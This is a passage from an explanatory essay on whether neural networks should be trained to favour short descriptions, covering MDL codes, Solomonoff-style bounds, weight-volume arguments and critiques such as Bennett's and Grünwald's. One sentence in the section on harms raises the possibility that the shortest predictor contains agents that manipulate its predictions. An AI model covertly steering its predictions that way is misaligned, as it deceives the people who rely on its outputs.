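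Real weights have limited precision, so no single weight could hold a novel. Abudy answers that a large network can spread the text over many weights. At 16 bits per weight, a book of three million characters would fit into a network with 1.5 million weights, which is small by current standards.

That answer is weaker if weights can only take values on a fixed grid. Every non-zero weight then adds at least a minimum amount to the penalty, so spreading a book over a million weights no longer keeps the penalty small. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a result for networks that have such weights and apply the same layers in a loop. The smallest penalty at which such a network can compute a function approaches the function's Kolmogorov complexity divided by the logarithm of that complexity, in units set by the grid. Weight decay therefore already penalizes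 length in these networks, up to that logarithmic factor, provided that training finds the best possible weights.

Lan and colleagues also admit that gradient descent would most probably never find such contrived weights. Their more realistic worry is that training will tune weights to several digits so that the network reproduces the frequencies of one particular sample. The objective can penalise such weights only if it includes a count of their digits.

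### Counting the bits in a network

The linguists use a code from the 2021 paper, which treats a network as a set of units joined by weighted connections. The description starts with the number of units and then gives, for each unit:

- its activation function, meaning the function it applies to its total input. A linear unit takes no extra bits, squaring takes 2, the ReLU, sigmoid and floor functions take 4, and a step function takes 8.
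- its outgoing connections. Each needs a target, a weight and one bit for whether the value arrives immediately or at the next time step.
- its bias, if it has one.

Each weight is a sign bit followed by a fraction. To send a whole number, the sender writes as many 1s as the number has binary digits, then a 0, then the digits themselves. The receiver counts the opening 1s to learn how many digits to expect. For example, 2 becomes 11010 and 5 becomes 1110101, so the weight +2/5 takes 1 + 5 + 7 = 13 bits.

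Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference from the usual penalties with the weights 1/10 and 1117/50,000:

| Weight | Decimal value | L2 penalty | Code length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 bits |
| 1/10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 13 bits |
| 1117/50,000 | 0.02234 | 0.0005 | 57 bits |

The L2 penalty is smallest for the weight that takes the most bits to write down.

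The same code also discourages fitting the sampling accidents. Suppose a network stores the stopping probability as a weight, and the generator happened to stop 30.7% of the time in a sample of 1,000 strings. Changing the weight from 3/10 to 307/1,000 shortens the encoding of the strings by about half a bit in total, but lengthens the encoding of the weight from 15 bits to 41. An objective that counts both lengths therefore keeps 3/10.

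Each connection also adds to the network's length. A connection to unit 3 with weight ½ takes 15 bits (5 for the target, 9 for the weight and 1 for the type), so adding it is worthwhile only if it saves more than 15 bits elsewhere. A network that gives the right probabilities for $a^nb^n$ at every length takes only 139 bits in this code, about as many as four conventional 32-bit weights.

Lan and colleagues chose by hand how much each activation function adds to a network's description length, to match an intuitive sense of simplicity. Favoring short fractions as weights is a similar choice. A network whose natural weights were multiples of π would have a long description in this code, however regular it was.

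### Earlier codes

In 1993, Hinton and van Camp argued in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* that a network generalises well if its weights contain much less information than the training outputs. They showed that weight decay is a crude version of minimum description length (MDL). If the sender and receiver agree to code weights using a bell curve of fixed width around zero, the number of bits needed for a weight grows with its square, as the weight decay penalty does. But this code sends every weight to the same fine precision, which wastes bits on weights that hardly affect the predictions.

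Their remedy was the variational code described earlier, in which imprecise weights take fewer bits to encode. They also replaced the single Gaussian with a mixture of five, whose positions and widths adapt during training, so weights that cluster around a few shared values also take fewer bits.

Hinton and van Camp tested their method on predicting the effectiveness of peptide molecules, using 105 training examples and a network with 521 weights. On a scale where always guessing the average scores 1, the test error was 0.967 without any penalty, 0.317 with carefully tuned weight decay and 0.286 with their method. But to get that result, they had to start the description-length penalty at a twentieth of its full strength and raise it gradually. The network with the lowest total description length always guessed the average, which they called "a serious embarrassment" for either MDL or their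 way of describing the weights.

A rough calculation suggests that the code used to describe the weights is the more likely cause. If the good network fitted its training examples about as well as the test examples, it saved about 95 bits on the 105 outputs compared with guessing the average. For a net saving, the network's description would have had to take fewer than 95 bits, or less than a fifth of a bit per weight. A code that describes each weight separately is unlikely to achieve that, even if the network has found a real regularity.

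Jürgen Schmidhuber tried a much more flexible code. He and Sepp Hochreiter had already studied "flat" minima, regions where the error stays roughly constant as the weights change, so the weights need little precision. Their *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994) used an MDL argument to link such regions to low overfitting. Schmidhuber's *Discovering Neural Nets with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability* (1997) measured the length of a program that writes the weights. Its search tries short programs first and gives them more running time, because its measure of complexity adds the logarithm of a program's running time to the program's length.

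Piepenbrock and Brugman (2020), in *Searching for Neural Networks with Low Kolmogorov Complexity*, reimplemented two of the experiments. In one, a single layer with 100 inputs must learn from three examples to count how many inputs are on. Many settings of the 100 weights fit the three examples, but only setting every weight to 1 gives the right count for every input. Listing those weights one by one would take 700 bits in the linguists' code, but a four-symbol program can produce them with two instructions, one that writes a 1 and one that jumps back to the start. The search found two programs of that length that fitted the three examples, and both gave the right answer on all the test inputs.

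Schmidhuber reported results only on toy problems and left larger applications to future work. But the counting task shows that a code for individual weights can't use a pattern that runs across all of them, even if it describes each weight in few bits.

### A code that loses to no other by more than a constant

Shaw and colleagues, at Google, argue more generally that each practical code captures some regularities in a network's weights and misses others. If the weights can't express a pattern in the data briefly, penalizing length may discourage the network from learning it. They therefore look for a code that can express every pattern a computer could exploit.

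They call a two-part code $U$ universal if, for every other two-part code $M$, there is a constant $c_M$ such that

$$L^*_U(Y\mid X) \;\le\; L^*_M(Y\mid X) + c_M$$

for every dataset. Here $L^*$ is the shortest total message (model plus labels $Y$, given the inputs $X$) that a code allows. The constant may depend on the rival code, but not on the data.

Two conditions are enough for this. The models must include every computable function from inputs to predictions, and for each function $f$, at least one model that computes it must have a length within a constant of the Kolmogorov complexity $K(f)$. Suppose the best model in the rival code takes 5,000 bits. A decoder for the rival code followed by those 5,000 bits is a program that computes the same function, so $K(f)$ is at most 5,000 plus the length of the decoder. The universal code therefore has a model of about that length that makes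 the same predictions and encodes the labels in the same number of bits. The decoder's length doesn't depend on the dataset, so it is part of the constant.

No actual transformer satisfies the first condition, because it has a fixed number of layers and a limited input length. Shaw and colleagues therefore consider a family of transformers of growing size. They call a family of codes asymptotically optimal if, as the limits on time and memory increase, the length of the shortest message falls to within a constant of its length under a universal code.

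To prove that such a family exists, they build transformers that simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a general-purpose computer. Most of the weights act as an interpreter for a program, $z$, which is stored in learnable "prompt tokens" placed before the input. More layers allow more steps of computation, and more prompt tokens allow longer programs. The code assigns each of these transformers a length of $|z|$ bits, the length of its program, so a transformer with a billion weights running a 200-bit program has a code length of only 200 bits.

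As a training objective this code would be useless, since it gives any transformer that isn't one of these simulators an infinite length. The second construction is more practical. It is a variational code with a learned mixture of Gaussians as the prior, much like Hinton and van Camp's, and ordinary gradient methods can be applied to it. What is new is a proof that such a code can be asymptotically optimal. The proof depends on sharing:

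1. All layers use the same weights, so the interpreter takes a constant number of bits however many layers there are.
2. The prompt tokens share a prior for each of their features. The part of the prompt that holds the program then takes $|z|$ bits in total.
3. Prompt positions beyond the end of the program don't affect the output. Their weights can keep the prior distribution, which takes no bits at all.

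Without this kind of sharing, the guarantee weakens. If every weight is encoded separately and uniformly, the bound on the model's length grows with the size of the network, even if the program stays the same. If the program is placed in the transformer's ordinary weight matrices instead of its prompt, the bound grows with the square of the program's length under standard compression methods.

Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantees little in practice. As with a change of reference machine, the constant becomes negligible only for large, complex datasets. Real models are also finite, and simulating a Turing machine makes poor use of a transformer, which is good at parallel and numerical computation. They therefore treat the simulation as a worst case and hope that a flexible prior will do better. The guarantee also holds only at the minimum of the objective, and in their test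 on a toy task, a hand-built transformer reached a far lower value than one trained from a random start. Like the Occam bound, the guarantee doesn't cover test data from another source.

### The correct rule should be a minimum

Researchers can test a prediction of the case for an explicit charge without searching for the best network. They start training from a golden network, which is built to solve the task exactly and known to do so. Abudy and colleagues reason that under a good objective, training should replace the golden network only with one that is at least as good.

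On almost any finite sample, the true rule should not be a minimum of prediction loss alone. If the true stopping probability is 0.3 but the generator happened to stop 30.7% of the time, moving the stored probability from 0.3 towards 0.307 lowers the loss. An L1 or L2 penalty adds a pull towards zero on every non-zero weight, but there is no reason for that pull to cancel the first one. With a charge for length, even a step from 3/10 to 301/1,000 adds 26 bits to the model and saves only a fraction of a bit on the data. The true rule should therefore be a minimum of the objective that includes this charge, but not of the usual one, whichever optimiser is used. Lan and colleagues tested this on an LSTM for $a^nb^n$, and Abudy and colleagues tested it on a wider set of small languages.

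Failing the test is more informative than passing it. If an objective gives a worse network a better score than the golden one, minimising it fully won't lead to the golden network. An objective that passes may still have a lower minimum elsewhere, as Hinton and van Camp's did at the network that always guessed the average. Passing also doesn't show that training can reach the golden network from a random start. The linguists' charge changes in jumps as a fraction gets longer or shorter, so gradient descent has no slope to follow.

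## The case that ordinary training already favours short descriptions

The golden-network argument is about the training objective, but the network that training produces also depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the optimiser. Defenders of ordinary training argue that these already favour networks with short descriptions, and that the usual loss already penalises complexity in models that learn from examples in their input. If they are right, an explicit penalty on the model's description length mostly duplicates what ordinary training already does.

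### Next-token loss as a prequential code

A large language model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. Researchers call this in-context learning. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024) argue in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* that next-token training makes this kind of learning favour simple models.

1. *The ideal.* The best learner would minimise $K(p) - \log_2 p(D)$, the bits for the model $p$ plus the bits for the data $D$. Nobody can compute $K(p)$.

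2. *A substitute.* The prequential code needs no value for $K(p)$. Let $T$ be a learning algorithm that turns the first $i$ examples into a model. The code length is
$$L_{\text{preq}}(D;T) = \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} -\log_2 p_{T(d_1,\dots,d_i)}(d_{i+1}).$$
As before, a model that takes many examples to pin down makes this sum longer.

3. *Training the learner.* Give $T$ adjustable parameters, and choose them to minimise the average code length over many datasets. A single dataset would not do, since $T$ could simply store it.

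4. *The identity.* A sequence model already has this form. At each position it reads the earlier items, and the activations it computes from them act as the fitted model that predicts the next item. Its next-token loss, added up over the sequence, is the sum in step 2.

Suppose we train a network on sequences of 1,000 coin tosses, using a different coin for each sequence, with biases spread evenly between 0 and 1. A network that predicts by Laplace's rule achieves the lowest possible average loss. On the earlier sequence with 900 heads, its loss is about 474 bits, or 5 more than if it had been given the bias at the start. Those 5 bits act as a penalty for describing the model, even though the training objective has no explicit term for it.

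Elmoznino and colleagues trained transformers on 10,000 small tasks of one kind, such as fitting a line, fitting a sum of sine waves, or scoring guesses in the code-breaking game Mastermind. They compared next-token training, where the transformer predicts the label of a new point, with a control that differed only in having to reproduce the label of a point already in its context. Both transformers had to compress the context into a short summary first, so the control couldn't look up the answer. With short contexts, the next-token transformer had lower error on new points in every kind of task, and the gap was larger on harder tasks. With long contexts, the two did equally well.

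This is expected because only the next-token transformer had been trained to do what the test measured. A second experiment gives more direct evidence of simplicity, because its summary was a list of polynomial coefficients from which the researchers could read off the fitted function. Given 15 noisy points from a line or a cubic, the control used high-degree terms to fit the noise, while the next-token transformer stayed closer to the true curve.

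A third experiment computed the loss on only the second half of each sequence. The networks then predicted worse from short contexts, though the difference disappeared beyond about 100 symbols. This matches the prediction from the coding argument, because most of a learner's extra bits come from the early items.

### What the next-token loss leaves out

The loss counts the description length of the model that the network fits in context, but not that of the network's weights. A receiver who doesn't already have the learner $T$ also needs a description of it, so the complete code length is $L_{\text{preq}}(D;T) + K(T)$. If $T$ is gradient descent, $K(T)$ is the length of a short program and hardly matters. If $T$ is a trained transformer, $K(T)$ includes the description length of its weights, which advocates of an explicit penalty want to count. Training on many tasks makes it harder for the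 weights to memorise any one of them, but it doesn't penalise the weights' description length.

This argument therefore doesn't apply to the linguists' LSTMs. All their training strings come from one language, so the networks store the rule for $a^nb^n$ in their weights and have no rule left to infer within a string. Their next-symbol loss measures only how well the weights fit the sample.

The prequential code described earlier does account for the weights, with gradient descent as the learner. But each update only lowers the loss on the current items. Although the total code length includes the extra bits needed while the model is still learning, no update changes gradient descent to shorten that total.

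An in-context learner's preference for simplicity also comes from its training tasks. If every training coin had landed heads either 10% or 90% of the time, the best network would never settle on a probability of ½, however simple a fair coin may be. Tasks that come from short programs should teach a preference for short programs. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* cites work by Grau-Moya and colleagues, who trained a network on the output of random programs to approximate Solomonoff's predictor in context. Other tasks teach other preferences, which may not transfer. Elmoznino and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, on Mastermind. It did worse than a rule that predicts each answer from its frequency so far, and far worse than a small transformer trained on Mastermind.

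One of their comparisons even counts against the claim that a charge on weights is redundant. Networks trained from scratch by gradient descent on each dataset needed more examples than the in-context learner. On linear regression, weight decay and early stopping shortened their prequential codes, so plain training had left some avoidable complexity in the weights. (With enough data, gradient descent caught up. On Mastermind it overtook the in-context learner, which underfitted.)

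### Why simple functions fill more of the weight space

The argument from volume does apply to a network's weights. It starts from the fact that behaviours needing only a short program get a larger share, even when every program has equal weight. There are $2^{1000}$ programs of exactly 1,000 bits. The one-line program for tails at every tenth toss needs only 184 bits. If the machine ignores whatever follows, the other 816 bits can take any values, so $2^{816}$ of the programs do the same thing. Their share is $2^{-184}$, the same weight that the Solomonoff prior gives to the one-line program.

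Weights can be redundant in the same way. If a network computes a function whenever 20 of its eight-bit weights have particular values, whatever the rest are, that function fills at least $2^{-160}$ of the weight space. A function that requires particular values for 40 weights may fill only $2^{-320}$. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) gives the intuition that complex functions typically need more conditions, and each extra condition shrinks the volume of suitable weights.

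A network with two weights shows the effect. Suppose it computes the probability of heads as $\tfrac12 + w_1w_2$, with each weight spread evenly between −0.707 and 0.707. To get a fair coin, one weight must be near zero, and the other can then take almost any value. About 23% of the weight settings give a probability within 0.03 of ½, but only 1.3% give one within 0.03 of 0.9. Taking $-\log_2$ of these shares, the fair coin takes 2.1 bits to describe and the biased coin 6.2. If a single weight stored the probability directly, each would take 4.1 bits. Multiplying two weights therefore shortens the fair coin's description without any penalty in the objective.

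Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) turn this into a two-part code in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. They use singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings make the same predictions. The sender specifies a function in $-\log_2 V$ bits, where $V$ is the share of weight space that comes within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of it. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, $V$ falls roughly as $\varepsilon^\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, so halving the tolerance adds about $\lambda$ bits. With a tolerance proportional to $1/n$ for $n$ data points, the model takes about $\lambda\log_2 n$ bits. If all $k$ parameters matter separately, $\lambda = k/2$, which gives the earlier $\tfrac{k}{2}\log_2 n$. In a neural network, free directions in weight space make $\lambda$ smaller, so $2\lambda$ acts as an effective number of parameters.

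If training picked weights at random until some setting fitted the data, it would favour simple functions, because they tend to fill more of the weight space. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) calculates that if the functions that fit fill a share $p$ of that space, the search takes $1/p$ guesses on average, so it can be quick when the target is simple. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* cites experiments in which weights found by random search generalised well, which suggests that gradient descent is not the only source of the preference. It also cites a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that, in wide feedforward networks, functions that a much narrower network could compute fill a disproportionately large volume.

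The training procedure may also favour short descriptions. Musat lists noisy gradient steps, early stopping and the choice of starting weights among the factors that favour small weights without an explicit penalty. By Musat's theorem about looped networks, training that favours small weights could also favour short programs, if it reaches the best possible weights.

### From weight volume to out-of-distribution prediction

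*From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) uses volume to link singular learning theory to algorithmic information theory, the field that includes Solomonoff induction. Its derivation assumes a Bayesian learner that starts with a uniform prior over weights, predicts with all the weight settings at once, and updates the probability of each as labels arrive.

Pick any one setting $w^*$ for comparison. Let $C(w^*,\varepsilon)$ be $-\log_2$ of the share of weight settings whose log-probabilities agree with those of $w^*$ to within $\varepsilon$ bits on every possible input. Over $N$ predictions,

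$$\text{expected loss of the learner} \;\le\; \text{expected loss of } w^* + C(w^*,\varepsilon) + N\varepsilon.$$

The proof is the dominance argument from Solomonoff's theorem, with volume in place of program length. The learner's probability for the whole run of labels is the average of the probabilities given by all the weight settings. Settings close to $w^*$ make up a share $2^{-C}$ of that average, and each gives the labels at least $2^{-N\varepsilon}$ times the probability that $w^*$ gives them. Taking logarithms gives the bound. If the share is $2^{-100}$ and the tolerance is 0.001 bits, the learner loses at most 200 bits more than $w^*$ over 100,000 predictions.

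The proof doesn't require the inputs to come from one source. A learner could see animals photographed outdoors and then animals photographed indoors, and the bound would cover the whole sequence. Standard singular learning theory can't establish this because it averages errors over the training distribution. Bushnaq avoids the restriction by counting only parameter settings that agree with $w^*$ on all inputs, which is a stricter test and leaves less volume.

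The bound still allows the learner to adopt a shortcut. Suppose a shortcut fills $2^{-50}$ of the weight space, the intended rule fills $2^{-100}$, and both fit the training data perfectly. After training, the shortcut is $2^{50}$ times as probable as the intended rule. When conditions change, the learner follows the shortcut until its mistakes have added about 50 bits of loss. That loss is tolerable for a learner that keeps receiving correct labels, but a network with frozen weights receives none and keeps using the shortcut.

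### Where volume and program length come apart

Bushnaq's bound uses volume in weight space rather than program length. Showing that the learner is a form of Solomonoff induction therefore also requires showing that short programs fill large volumes, which depends on the architecture. The earlier counting task is a counterexample, because a four-symbol program can generate the correct weights, 100 copies of 1, but they fill no more of the weight space than any other exact list of 100 numbers. With a uniform prior, volume therefore gives this regular solution no advantage over a patternless one.

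A looped transformer could do better, because some of its layers could simulate a universal machine and others could store a program for it. A shorter program would leave more storage weights free. Bushnaq proposed this in *Proof idea*, an earlier sketch, and the mathematician Daniel Murfet, who co-wrote the paper by Urdshals and colleagues, challenged it in the comments. Murfet pointed out that Solomonoff's bound contains Kolmogorov complexity because Solomonoff's prior assigns probability by program length. With continuous network weights, the prior contributes only a constant to the bound, while the main term, $\lambda\log n$, grows with the data. Bushnaq replied that the architecture puts program length into the prior, so nobody needs to add it by hand.

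Murfet and Bushnaq ended up agreeing that the program's length, times a factor for storing it in weights, is an upper limit on the learning coefficient, but that the coefficient can be much lower. Murfet's example is a program that stores its bits with error correction, so that small changes to the weights do no harm. Bushnaq accepted that calling the coefficient "sort of" Kolmogorov complexity had been misleading.

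The strength of the guarantee also depends on the storage factor. In Bushnaq's first construction, each program bit took $f(\tfrac92 + \tfrac52 d)$ bits of weights, where $f$ is the number of bits per weight and $d$ is the width of the transformer's main data path. With 16-bit weights and a width of 1,000, that is about 40,000 bits. The guarantee for a 1,000-bit program would then allow about 40 million bits of error, which makes it useless for most datasets. Bushnaq hoped to reduce the factor to one but had not done so by the time of *From SLT to AIT*. That post leaves the equivalence as a conjecture and calls it "likely false" for arbitrary architectures.

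Musat found a further obstacle in looped transformers that draw every weight independently from one distribution. As the network grows, the expected number of non-zero weights either stays finite, in which case almost every network produces no output, or goes to infinity, in which case networks with small weight norms become vanishingly rare. Musat leaves open whether the second case could still favour short programs. Shaw and colleagues' practical code for transformers avoids some of these problems by sharing weights and priors, which ordinary training doesn't do automatically.

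For networks without loops, Bushnaq expects volume to track something closer to circuit size than to program length. The difference matters for $a^nb^n$ because a short program with a loop can compare the two counts in a string of any length, while a circuit needs more parts for longer strings.

### Gradient descent does not sample by volume

Even if short programs fill the most volume, gradient descent might not find them. It follows one path from one starting point, whereas the derivation assumes a learner that weighs every setting. Kaarel Hänni and Dmitry Vaintrob raise this objection in *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, a published discussion with Bushnaq.

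Their main example is parity. Each input is a string of bits, and the label says whether an odd number of bits in some hidden subset are 1. With 100 input bits, naming the subset takes only 100 bits. Each example rules out about half of the remaining subsets, so slightly more than 100 examples identify the right one, and simple linear algebra can find it. But a guess that gets one member of the subset wrong is correct on exactly half of all inputs, so gradient descent gets almost no signal that the guess is close. Vaintrob concludes that training prefers efficient solutions only among small changes to what the network already computes. Bushnaq agrees and describes the volume account as a simplified first approximation.

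Hänni also doubts that the Bayesian learner is a good ideal. Many combinations of architecture and prior probably generalise badly, and Hänni knew of no good evidence that Bayesian learning on networks generalises as well as gradient descent does. If it doesn't, volume can't fully explain why ordinary training works.

The preference can also be too weak. There are up to about $2^K$ functions of complexity $K$. If each filled a share of $2^{-K/2}$, any simple function would still have a larger share than any complex one, but the functions of complexity 100 would together fill about $2^{40}$ times the share of those of complexity 20. Mingard and colleagues describe a case like this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023). When random weights are large enough to put a deep network in what physicists call a chaotic regime, the network's bias towards simplicity no longer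 makes up for the greater number of complex functions, so most random networks compute complex functions. Whether the architecture favours short descriptions can therefore depend on the scale of the starting weights.

Ordinary training may instead favour the wrong kind of simplicity. The 2019 paper found a bias towards functions with low entropy, which give the same answer to almost every input. The parity function has a short program but the highest possible entropy, since it outputs 1 for exactly half of all inputs. Sterkenburg extends the earlier objection to such networks, arguing that comparing their prior to Solomonoff's doesn't explain why their prior suits the data. Even so, a bias that suits most real datasets would be enough to make an explicit penalty for long descriptions redundant on them.

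### What the view predicts

If ordinary training already favours short descriptions, networks trained without an explicit penalty on description length should still have short codes, whether researchers compress the weights or measure the prequential regret. Adding the penalty should shorten those codes only slightly and hardly change the error on new data.

When ordinary training misses a short rule, the remedy depends on why. In the counting task, the architecture gives the regular solution no advantage, so a penalty on description length could help if the code used to measure length can express repetition. With parity, the short solution exists but gradient descent gets no signal towards it, so a penalty would improve that solution's score without making it easier to find.

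## The case that rewarding compression misleads or harms

Critics doubt that short descriptions are the right goal for networks, although advocates of explicitly rewarding compression and defenders of ordinary training both accept that goal. Some argue that a good hypothesis rules out little, whatever its length. Others show that minimum description length (MDL) can keep selecting bad models when every available model is wrong, or that some tasks need more complex functions than networks tend to learn. Another objection is that the shortest predictor might contain agents that manipulate its predictions.

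### The weakest hypothesis instead of the shortest

*The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (Bennett, 2023) distinguishes the length of a hypothesis from how much it excludes, two properties that Occam's razor tends to conflate. For example, the claim "all things are blue crabs" is short but rules out almost everything.

Bennett starts from a finite vocabulary of facts, each true or false in any state of the world. A statement is a set of facts that can all be true together, and its length is the number of facts in it. Its extension is the set of all statements that include it, and its weakness is the size of that extension. A task consists of some incomplete descriptions, called situations, and the completions of them that count as correct. A hypothesis $h$ fits the task if

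$$Z_S \cap Z_h = D,$$

where $Z_S$ contains every completion of the situations, $Z_h$ is the extension of $h$, and $D$ contains the correct completions. In words, $h$ must allow all the correct completions and no others.

Suppose a learner sees two unicycles that count as correct, and a skateboard and a harp that don't. "Is a unicycle" fits these examples with one fact. "Has wheels and has pedals" also fits, but takes two. The longer hypothesis is weaker, in the sense that it allows more complete descriptions of objects, including those of bicycles and tricycles. MDL favors "is a unicycle" because it is shorter, while Bennett's rule favors "has wheels and has pedals" because it is weaker.

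Bennett tested both rules on binary addition and multiplication. Each problem had 16 strings, made of four bits of input and four of output. The program deleted the bit at one position from every string, showed the learner some of the complete strings, and counted a success only if the learner's hypothesis recovered exactly the right 16. These are the success rates:

| Strings shown | Addition, weakest | Addition, shortest | Multiplication, weakest | Multiplication, shortest |
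|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 27% | 13% | 16% | 8% |
| 14 | 68% | 24% | 46% | 21% |

The weakest hypothesis succeeded 1.1 to 5 times as often as the shortest. The factor of five comes from success rates of 5% and 1%, with margins of error of 2.6 and 1.1 percentage points. The addition result with 14 strings is better evidence because its 44-point gap is far larger than the margins of error, which are about 10 points on each side.

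### What the uniform distribution does

Bennett also offers a proof that weakness is the best possible guide if all tasks are equally likely. Let $N$ be the number of possible decisions outside the situations already seen, and let $N_h$ be the number of these that a hypothesis $h$ allows. Any subset of the $N$ decisions might be the correct one, so there are $2^N$ possibilities. Bennett counts $h$ as generalising in $2^{N_h}$ of them, so its probability of generalising is $2^{N_h-N}$, which is highest for the weakest hypothesis.

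This count is looser than Bennett's own definition of fitting a task. Suppose three new objects arrive: a unicycle, a bicycle and a scooter without pedals. There are eight possible sets of correct answers. "Is a unicycle" allows one object, so in the proof it counts as fitting two of the eight sets. "Has wheels and has pedals" allows two objects, so it counts as fitting four. But three of those four sets leave out an object that the hypothesis allows, so the hypothesis would accept a wrong answer. If a hypothesis must allow exactly the correct answers, each of the two fits one set in eight. In general, each hypothesis matches exactly one set of correct decisions for any given new situations, so a uniform distribution gives weakness no advantage, as in Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem.

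Bennett (2024), in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, defends the uniform distribution as impartial because nothing in the environment itself makes one task more valuable than another, but impartiality between tasks doesn't fix the proof. The proof does apply to a learner that is penalized only for excluding a correct answer, never for allowing a wrong one. Bennett notes that such a learner should exclude nothing when it has no data.

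The arithmetic results don't depend on the proof, because addition and multiplication are not a uniform sample of tasks. They show that weakness beat length on two operations, with length measured in one logical notation. An advocate of MDL can reply that the notation was a poor code. By the Kraft inequality, some code gives the shortest codewords to the weakest hypotheses, and under that code MDL would have made Bennett's choices. Bennett comes close to agreeing in a later paper. He proves that if the vocabulary contains every possible fact, a single fact can express any hypothesis, so length carries no information. He then argues that short hypotheses often generalise in practice because engineers and natural selection tend to produce languages in which weak constraints have short forms. On this account, penalising length can still work, but only with a well-designed code.

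In 1996 Geoffrey Webb challenged Occam's razor in machine learning by adding branches to decision trees built by the standard program C4.5. The branches did not change the trees' performance on the training data, but the larger trees predicted new cases more accurately on average across a range of common test problems. Pedro Domingos reviewed the evidence in 1999 and accepted that simplicity helps people understand models, but rejected the claim that simpler models are generally more accurate. Webb chose where to add branches by assuming that similar objects tend to belong to the same class. His result is therefore evidence against using tree size to measure simplicity, but a compression code based on similarity might have favoured the same predictions.

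### When every available model is wrong

MDL's convergence guarantee doesn't apply when no candidate model matches the source of the data. In *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, Grünwald and Langford construct such a problem, in which MDL keeps choosing a bad classifier no matter how much data it receives.

Each example's label is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each example also has an infinite list of features, numbered from 0, and classifier $k$ predicts that the label equals feature $k$. Feature 0 differs from the label at random 20% of the time. The other features all equal the label on easy examples, and each is an independent fair coin toss on hard ones. If 60% of examples are hard, classifier 0 is the best, with an error rate of 20% compared with 30% for every other classifier.

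In a sample of 1,000 examples, about 600 are hard. The chance that a particular bad classifier gets all the hard ones right is $2^{-600}$, but the list is endless, so one of the first $2^{600}$ or so probably does. Naming that classifier takes about 600 bits, and it has no mistakes to encode. Classifier 0 takes almost no bits to name, but it makes about 200 mistakes, and specifying which labels it got wrong takes about 717 bits. MDL therefore picks the lucky classifier, which then gets 30% of new examples wrong. Ten times as much data would multiply both totals by about ten, so MDL would pick another lucky classifier.

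In general, MDL prefers a bad classifier with error rate $\mu'$ to the best one, with error rate $\mu$, whenever

$$2\mu' < H(\mu), \qquad H(\mu) = -\mu\log_2\mu - (1-\mu)\log_2(1-\mu).$$

The gap between the two error rates can approach 16 percentage points when the best classifier errs 20% of the time. The gap arises because the code for the labels falsely assumes that a classifier is equally likely to err on every input. Here the other features reveal where classifier 0 errs, because they all match the correct label on easy examples.

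The construction needs infinitely many classifiers and a code whose length grows slowly, at about $\log_2 k$ bits for classifier $k$. If the code length grows $d$ times as fast, the condition becomes $2d\mu' < H(\mu)$, and the possible gap shrinks.

The failure here is overfitting, which a heavier penalty on length fixes, so the result isn't evidence against penalizing length. MDL overfits because it gives one bit of model the same weight as one bit of data. Grünwald and Langford prove that choosing the classifier with the smallest Occam bound converges to the best error rate. With 1,000 examples, the bound is about 0.46 for the lucky classifier, all of it from the length term, and about 0.26 for classifier 0.

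Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) give a less artificial example in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. They fitted polynomials to data in which about half the points lie exactly at the origin and the rest scatter around a flat line at zero. The points at the origin have no noise, which breaks the standard assumption that noise is equally large everywhere. With 100 points, Bayesian averaging over polynomials of degree up to 50 produced a wiggly curve that predicted badly. In their main experiments, with ordinary linear inputs, the averaging put its weight on larger and larger models as the data grew.

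Their repair gives the data less weight. In the terms of a two-part code, the learner minimises

$$|H| + \eta\,|D{:}H|,$$

with a learning rate $\eta$ below 1. In the classifier example, setting $\eta$ to 0.8 reduces the 717 bits to 574, so classifier 0 wins. Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, chooses $\eta$ by checking how well the learner predicts each point from the ones before it. It settled on about 0.4 for the polynomials, where it predicted well. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) adds that standard MDL can't learn $\eta$ from the data, though the same repair should work for MDL methods in general. It also warns that a finite list of models is only partial protection, since MDL may choose arbitrarily bad ones until the sample is quite large.

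The polynomial example also shows that better compression can come with worse predictions. Averaging many bad curves can encode the data in fewer bits than the best single curve, even though the average has a larger squared error. This is a problem for a learner judged on squared error, though not for one judged only on code length. Grünwald and van Ommen call the effect hypercompression and leave open how often it happens with real data.

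### Tasks that need a more complex function

Most networks use activation functions like the ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Such networks tend to represent smooth functions. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) investigated where this preference is a handicap. They replaced the ReLU with a curve defined by about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop repeatedly trained new networks with the curve, and an outer loop adjusted the curve to improve performance on held-out data. They measured a network's complexity by its total variation, which is how much its output rises and falls along straight lines between training inputs.

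On four standard image-classification datasets, the learned curves hardly helped. When the search started from a ReLU, it ended close to the GeLU, a smoothed ReLU already in wide use. The learned curves gave clearly higher accuracy when the networks had to output the class as a number, such as 7 for a picture of a seven, instead of choosing among ten classes. On that task, the more accurate networks computed more complex functions.

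On 16 datasets of tabular data, ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, which can change their answer abruptly at a threshold. Learned curves closed the gap. The best level of complexity varied from one table to another, though, and on some of them a low level was best. The gains were largest in modular arithmetic, where networks with learned curves mastered addition modulo 27 about ten times faster. A single curve trained on 22 arithmetic tasks together raised average accuracy from 19.9% to 61.5%. (Learned curves could also steer networks away from a shortcut, though not completely.)

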